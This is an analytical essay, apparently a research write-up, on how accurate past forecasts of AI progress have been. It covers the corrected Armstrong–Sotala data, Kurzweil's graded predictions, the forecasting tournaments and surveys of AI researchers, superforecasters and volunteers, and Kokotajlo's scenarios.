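Sotala accepted the correction in his post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what his codes for the data meant. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them, and Grace published his results.

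| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were four times as likely as people outside the field to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and half of the outsiders' predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Other AI researchers were in between. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little, but the data don't support the claim that experts and non-experts predict the same dates.

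Past predictions also don't show that AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts guesses that a group's median could be about two decades earlier because optimists tend to join the field. A 2010 prediction of human-level AI in 10 to 25 years covers 2020 to 2035, so it could still be right. If it is, AGI researchers as a group will have been closer than the general public, though perhaps only because they were optimists.

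The error has also persisted despite being corrected. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014, before anyone had noticed the error. They added that the expert predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-expert ones 27, but that comparison used the same mislabelled groups. In April 2026, almost ten years after Grace's correction, Sarma and colleagues quoted the 2012 paper in their RAND report as evidence that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", and cited it again as documentation of the limits of timeline predictions. Language models wrote most of the first draft of that report, and people checked the facts. Grace and Sotala had published the correction on websites, where someone reading only the original paper could easily miss it.

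Sarma and colleagues' main point about calibration does not depend on the mistake. But a reader of their report would think that someone had compared experts with non-experts and found no difference, when no one had.

### What remains of the 2012 findings

Sotala argued that the paper's overall conclusion still stood, because experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists would expect expertise to be hard to acquire on a task like this. The first two reasons are weaker than they seem. The third is based on the features of the task, so it never depended on the spreadsheet.

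Because the predictions disagree so widely, many of them must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts points out that the predictions taken together could still be informative. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox and their guesses range from 300 to 900 kilograms, most of them are far off, but their median may be close. This works for AI only if people's errors cancel out instead of all being in the same direction.

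In an online discussion of *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, Armstrong had the impression that predictors very rarely referred to one another and that many were guessing individually. Such independence would help errors cancel, but Muehlhauser found reasons to doubt it. He examined an edited version of the collection with 65 forecasts, and 46 of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one writer's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The futurists talked to one another on mailing lists, and one of them had co-founded the institute that paid for the search, so a search by people with different contacts might have found different predictions.

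Most people in the collection had also chosen to make their predictions public, and someone who thinks AI is a century away has less reason to write a book about it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of forecasting AI, roughly compares public statements with surveys of similar groups. The survey dates were up to 23 years later.

The failed predictions are also poor evidence because only people who expected AI early could have been proved wrong by 2012. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed is a failure, so all 15 that had come due by then were bound to have failed. Predictions for 2090 could not yet be counted as failures, however badly reasoned they were. If AI arrives in 2035, everyone who predicted 2090 will be wrong by 55 years, a bigger error than most of the early ones.

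The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years largely remains after the correction, since Armstrong still saw it in every group except the outsiders. This isn't necessarily a mistake, though people often treat it as proof that forecasters aren't learning. Suppose that in any year when AI hasn't yet arrived, it has a 3.4% chance of arriving. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then always about 50%, so "twenty years" is the right median in 1960 and again in 1980. But the forecaster's confidence in the 3.4% should change over time. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without AI is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. A forecaster who had said "twenty years" since the 1950s should therefore have started to suspect by the 2010s that the rate was too high, unless there was new evidence that AI was getting closer.

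### If experts and non-experts had agreed

Even if Armstrong and Sotala had labelled everyone correctly and still found that experts and non-experts predicted human-level AI equally far in the future, that would have shown less than people usually conclude from it.

With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the gap between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. That figure treats all 95 predictions as independent, but some people made several, so the true margin is wider. The comparison could therefore have missed a substantial difference between the groups.

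The graphs also showed how many years away each person thought human-level AI was, regardless of when they made the prediction. A researcher who said "twenty years" in 1965 and a journalist who said it in 2010 would appear at the same point on the graph, even though the researcher had predicted 1985, which was wrong, and the journalist 2030, which may be right. Armstrong and Sotala noted that similar graphs do not rule out experts being more accurate.

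If experts and laypeople had predicted the same dates at the same time, their predictions would eventually prove equally accurate, since human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. Experts might still know something, because laypeople may get their dates from experts, as AI Impacts points out. Patients who have all asked a doctor will give the same answers as the doctor, but that doesn't mean medical training is useless. For these reasons, AI Impacts considered the finding, if true, only weak evidence against expertise.

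### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that comes from "grind" and progress that needs "insight", and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect this distinction. Grind is steady work that money and effort can speed up, and people predict it fairly well. For example, video games usually come out later than promised, but the promised dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, is an example of grind across a whole industry.

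Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians rarely tried to say when someone would prove it, because nobody knew what idea the proof would need. Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't imminent.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the proof.

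The hint from the problem's age was not unreasonable. A simple way to turn age into a probability is to assume that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the time the problem stays open. By 2012 the hypothesis had been open for 153 years, so the chance of a solution within the next 14 would be 14 ÷ (153 + 14), or about 8%. An event with an 8% chance can still happen, but the calculation leaves out how quickly mathematicians' tools might improve, which turned out to matter a great deal. To do better in 2012, a forecaster would have had to foresee AI that could help with research mathematics, which is close to the problem AGI forecasters are trying to solve.

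The proof also makes the distinction between insight and grind less clear. Nobody could schedule when human mathematicians would have the idea they needed, but if companies can get such ideas by running AI systems for longer, some insight will become a kind of grind. Forecasts based on spending and computing power would then account for more of the progress needed for AGI than they seemed to in 2012. A forecaster who expects AGI late can answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and that the missing ideas about intelligence may be harder to check.

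Armstrong and Sotala said that a forecast based on grind is only as good as its argument that AI needs no new insight, but they did not say that people should prefer such forecasts. They also said that many forecasters left this argument out. A typical forecaster estimated the brain's computing power, used Moore's law to find the year when computers would match it, and assumed that AI would follow.

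### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the best-known forecasters of human-level AI, has also made many predictions that people can check. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted what technology would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer graded at least ten statements in a random order. They were to count a prediction as true if it had come true as late as 2011. Of their 531 verdicts, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", with the rest undecided, so 42% were broadly true. Another group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives their combined figures as 30% true and 57% false, but this exercise was less rigorous because the order was not randomised.

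Assessments that Kurzweil made or commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one case and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. His admirers usually repeat the second figure. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called it "a stunning 86% accuracy rate" and explained that 12 of the 127 successes were only "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

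Part of the difference comes from how the graders divided Kurzweil's predictions, which they split into 172, 108 or 147 pieces. A paragraph with one good guess and two bad ones scores differently depending on how they divide it. But this alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 94%. Even the two groups of volunteers, who had no reputation at stake, differed by 12 percentage points.

His predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them in 2020, about half of the verdicts were plain "false" and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers were unanimous on just five predictions, all of which they judged false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality, including one that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

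None of these percentages measures skill directly. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told graders to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. The prediction with the best average grade was that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Kurzweil deserves some credit for that, since plenty of people in 1999 had more utopian expectations, but it was much easier to predict than a new kind of computer.

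Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same difficulty with old forecasts in general. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration or calculate a Brier score. There is also usually no simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with. Kurzweil's 42% would look impressive if a well-informed engineer making equally specific predictions in 1999 would have scored 15%, and ordinary if the engineer would have scored 45%, but nobody collected such predictions. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were specific enough to fail easily, but they called this a subjective view.

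They were less impressed by Kurzweil's opinion of his own record, which suggested to them that he was not learning from his mistakes. They advised giving more weight to his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, than to his judgement about what would follow from that growth. Kurzweil also predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing as convincingly as a person. That date depends on both the trend in computing and his judgement of how much computing such a machine needs, and the gradings support the trend more than his judgement.

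## Which groups have been most accurate about recent AI progress?

The people who graded Kurzweil's predictions had no probabilities to score and no rival forecasts to compare with his. Since 2016, several projects have collected both by asking AI researchers, superforecasters and the public about specific milestones, benchmark scores and revenues. Many of those questions now have answers, and nearly every group expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though some were much further off than others.

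### The 2022 tournament

The cleanest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions at the same time. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. An earlier post, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other accounts reverse the two numbers, but the groups were so close in size that this doesn't matter for the results.

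Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after a discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the two groups hardly moved towards each other in four months of argument. The groups therefore stayed distinct enough to compare, and their forecasts reflect much more thought than most survey answers.

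By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI ability. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

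| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, the superforecasters by more than the experts. One reason may be that they expected little growth in investment, which would give them less reason to expect big jumps in test scores. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' estimates of yearly growth in spending on AI training range from 6.4% to 11%, the experts' from 5.7% to 19.5%, and Epoch AI's from 34% to 91.4%.

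These results are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who got that wrong was likely to get all four wrong.

### Better on AI, level overall

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the least accurate group, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant.

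The experts' AI forecasts may have been more accurate partly because the experts expected technology in general to advance quickly. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will do well on AI in these years and badly on hydrogen, without special knowledge of either. This can't fully explain the AI result, because the AI and climate experts were not all the same people, but it is a reason not to credit that result entirely to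 knowledge of AI.

On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability was nearly four times the superforecasters', but their Brier scores would have been about 0.84 and 0.95, which are both very poor. If all four AI results are treated as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' total score is about 0.94 worse than the experts'. That is an average of 0.025 per question over 38 questions, and the superforecasters could cancel it by scoring about 0.028 better than the experts on each of the other 34. The organisers did not score the tournament this way, but the illustration shows how a wide gap on a few questions can disappear from an overall average.

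The AI questions are more relevant to AGI than the price of hydrogen is. But there are only four of them and they overlap, whereas the finding that the groups were equally accurate comes from a broader set of questions.

Both groups easily beat the public. A sample of educated laypeople scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change is hard to beat on questions about the use of nuclear weapons, but it would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

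Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. In this tournament, at least, combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have. Even so, the median did not beat trend extrapolation. The organisers also found almost no relation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

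### Volunteers who expected AGI soon

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited readers to forecast where AI would be a year later. The 421 people who took part are the volunteers whose median date for HLMI was 2030, and they differed from the XPT's participants. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

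The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised several of the starting scores, so the table gives the scores after that announcement.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
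| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline that human experts set. Epoch AI described the median forecasts as mostly "on the money" when the best known OSWorld score was 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the median forecast's error on that benchmark. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 30 for a forecast of no change from the starting scores.

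Timing also helped them, because some answered after seeing o3's FrontierMath score. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a progress check on the survey, found that the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before o3 was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before its deadline. The nearly perfect 40% is due in large part to the people who answered later. The RE-Bench result is rough, since it comes from one model's performance on five of the seven tasks.

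Forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were off by 20 points. Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because doing so would invite scrutiny. People forecasting a benchmark have to predict what companies will report as well as what the models can do.

The volunteers did worse on questions with less data behind them. One survey question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning revenue over a recent month or similar period scaled up to a year. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure given in the survey was out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Tripling the correct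 starting figure would have given $19.2 billion.

The volunteers erred in the other direction about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those medians give a Brier score of about 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to conclude much.

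These people may have done well on benchmarks simply because they were optimists in a good year for AI. The survey allows a partial check. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were very slightly less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This only compares strong enthusiasts with moderate ones, so it doesn't tell us how people who expect HLMI in 2070 would have done.

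### The LEAP panel so far

LEAP, the standing panel whose median expert expects AGI in 2050, should eventually provide a much better test because hundreds of experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute that runs it has apparently not yet published accuracy scores for the whole panel, but events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts.

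In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

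Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, puts the best score by the end of 2025 higher, at 53% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The small size of the hard set may help to explain the difference. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. A later model or another set of problems might have produced eight. But 53% is also what the best model scored on *medium* problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, when no model could solve any hard ones. Todd may have picked up the wrong number. The 33% figure is safer, and it is already more than double the experts' forecast for 2026.

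The gain from GPT-5.2 is also less dramatic than it looks. The four leading models before it had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five. The test is so short that each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points to a model's score.

FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems, gives stronger evidence. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. About half a year before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest's volunteers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. If the two surveys counted scores in the same way, junior enthusiasts clearly did better here than a panel of distinguished experts and superforecasters.

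The panel has also forecast results from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest horizon any model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. In May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two. Todd, who had predicted 6 hours, thought in October that his forecast was on track.

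On this benchmark, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts or the public. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters may have learnt from earlier misses, or METR's steady trend may suit people who are used to extrapolating.

Todd reports other underestimates. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. But he adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment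 by now.

A running tally like this is biased towards finding underestimates. A forecast of 14% by the end of 2026 is clearly too low once a model has scored 33%, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until its deadline arrives. The XPT's Olympiad question has the same flaw, because it was about the year in which AI would win gold and so could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won. Leaving it out makes little difference, since the experts still averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12% on the other three tests.

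Group medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Superforecasters as a group have a reputation for underestimating AI, yet a quarter of them predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench problems by 2030. If the accurate forecasters are scattered through both groups, scoring "superforecasters" and "experts" as groups may be a mistake.

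### AI researchers and the 2016 milestones

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers about milestones since 2016, when 352 of them gave dates for 32 achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded those answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and called the panel's accuracy "mind-boggling". The panel's median date for an AI that could write a good high-school history essay was 2023, the same year he judged that the milestone was reached. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six later. Only one miss, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

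He counts six milestones as late or overdue, but his tables list at least seven. Two of the six he counts as early, making a 3D model of a scene from video and transcribing accented speech as well as a person, are marked as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but as not achieved in his table for a later one. Without those two, only four came early. If anything, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were slightly too optimistic.

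Comparing the number of early and late arrivals is unfair, because a milestone with a median date of 2050 can come early but can't yet be late. A fairer use of the same data is to compare the number of milestones expected by 2023 with the number achieved. Eleven of the 32 milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier, and Alexander's table for that survey lists 11 as achieved, so the researchers seem to have been right about how much progress there would be. But only five milestones are on both lists. The researchers expected AI to manage StarCraft, laundry and telephone banking by 2023, but it instead explained its moves in computer games and answered open-ended questions.

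AI Impacts put the same questions to about 740 researchers in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander wrote, all of them before the new median dates, and eight fell outside the 90% range. Some had happened before the survey began. The AI Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have been confused to find a finished task on the list, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months later, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

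Alexander suggests that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. People without a worked-out view may give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about seven years", whatever year it is. In 2016 that answer meant 2023, which looks prescient, but in 2022 it meant 2029. The survey data partly support this explanation. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone became three years later. It would have become six years later if researchers had only been giving a reasonable-sounding number of years, and would not have changed if they had been predicting a fixed date and had no new information.

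*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 2022 survey in arguing that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did, which seems to contradict the XPT result. But the two groups of experts were quite different. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading conferences, most of whom had no particular reason to think about when AI would write essays. The XPT's experts spent months on their forecasts and had an incentive to get them right. Publishing in machine learning was not enough to prevent large errors in 2022.

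Alexander also reports results for Metaculus. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, compared its predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a formula that estimates an event's chances from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Its forecasters knew something about AI, but their advantage there was only about 70% as large as it was over all questions. The AI questions may have been harder, which would explain the difference.

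### The forecasts about mathematics

The largest recorded misses concern mathematics. The researchers' median date for AI that could prove theorems fit for the top journals was 2066 in 2016 and 2037 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the next survey, in which the median moved later. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives that survey's medians as 22 years for such theorems, or about 2045, and 27 years for a famous unsolved problem, or about 2050.

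The example in the question was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The 2050 date is oddly late, because the same survey's median for HLMI was 2047. Taken at face value, the two dates mean that AI would do every task better than human workers and then take three more years to solve one of these problems. This is another sign that respondents answered each question separately, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, since human mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

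In December 2024 AI Impacts asked again. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and Todd reports a median of about 2054, four years later than the previous median, even though AI had got much better at mathematics in the year between. In September 2026, about 28 years before the median date, AI produced a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations for fluid flow, Todd reports. In November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in the computer-checked proof that Williams reported.

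The median doesn't show how likely the researchers thought 2026 was, but other forecasters gave probabilities for the near future. LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". A forecast of 10% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81. This miss would be easier to forgive if the same people, or people like them, hadn't made the same mistake about the Olympiad and FrontierMath.

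Metaculus users gave an earlier date. In mid-2026, their median forecast on *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had made forecasts. The question also has stricter criteria, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so it would resolve some time after the problem was solved.

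Todd names one person, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who predicted this in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his error. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score tends to double, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect 10% to be followed by 12%. Forecasters who make this mistake will underestimate progress on every benchmark in its early stages, but they can correct it with practice, and Todd says his forecasts improved once he had. The size of the gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas was uncertain, and practice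 with benchmarks would not have settled it beforehand.

### Comparing the groups

None of these projects tested every group on the same questions, so ranking the groups would be misleading. The AI Digest's volunteers had the most accurate benchmark forecasts, but they were forecasting one year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting almost three. In the XPT, where superforecasters and experts answered the same AI questions, the experts were closer. Published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did worst, though those surveyed in 2016 had judged the overall pace of progress well. All of these results come from a decade, and mostly from four years, in which AI progressed faster than expected. Results from such a period favor whoever expected the most progress, and they can't show which group would notice a slowdown first.

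| Group | Questions | Direction of error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT domain experts | Four AI tests, forecast in 2022 | Too slow | Gave the outcomes 24.6% on average |
| XPT superforecasters | The same four tests | Too slow | Gave the outcomes 9.7% on average |
| AI Digest volunteers | Four benchmarks scored in percentages, end of 2025 | Too low on three, too high on one | About 10 percentage points on average |
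| AI Digest volunteers | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | Too low | $16 billion against $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest volunteers | Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem | Too high | 2% against about 0.6% |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Too low | 14% against at least 33% |
| Most of the LEAP panel | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Too low | Below 32%, against 94% by September |
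| LEAP experts and superforecasters | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Probably too low | 3.4 and 3.5 hours, against 3.1 reached by May |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 32 milestones, judged in 2023 | Mixed | 11 due and 11 achieved, but only 5 in common |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Nine milestones achieved by 2023 | Too slow | Eight outside the 90% range |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | A problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Too slow | 28 years |
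| Metaculus users | 56 yes-or-no questions about AI | Not reported | Beat a simple formula by 0.88 points, against 1.25 on all questions |

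## Do any individuals, company leaders or published scenarios stand out?

A few people may have done much better than the average superforecaster or AI researcher. Several individuals have published detailed predictions about AI and won a reputation for foresight. Their records are harder to judge than the groups', because most of them gave no probabilities, and they or their colleagues assigned many of the grades.

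### An essay from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has the best-known record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote his best guess about the first year, assumed it had come true, and then guessed what would follow.

Many of the guesses were good. He expected excitement about AI to grow through 2023, when companies would be spending over $100 million to train a model and earning it back within about a year. He expected the United States and China to fight over chips. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, in teams he called "bureaucracies". This is close to how AI agents now work. He also predicted that AI assistants would take off in 2026 and that AI would not yet have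 raised GDP growth.

Other guesses were bad. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, which would help split the internet into separate systems for rival political camps. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. He also thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research.

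In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a volunteer graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, which leaves out two predictions. Kokotajlo was completely right on 7 of 9 predictions for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The volunteer spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on a later scenario. Kokotajlo seemed better at predicting technology than its social effects, and if anything had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

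Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but he didn't say how much bigger would count as substantial. The volunteer listed this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among his misses because companies did train some bigger models that year. Kokotajlo accepted Collier's point.

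Scott Alexander was even more enthusiastic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right," then admitted that this was not literally true. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. Alexander was by then one of Kokotajlo's co-authors and was introducing their new scenario.

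Even a strict grader would probably find the essay impressive. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, chatbots would learn to reason at length, and agents would come next. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. That admission is important for anyone choosing whom to trust on dates. It would also help to know how other people's forecasts from 2021 would score under the same rules. The volunteer's only comparison was with Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness against Kokotajlo's 1.43, but Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

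### AI 2027 and its pace

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. They filled it with numbers so that people could check it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the first year themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis.

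They reached these figures by estimating a multiplier for each quantity they could measure, then combining the multipliers into one number. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast, so that six months of the scenario take a year in reality.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), so AI would take over programming around the end of 2027. The same calculation puts superhuman AI in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

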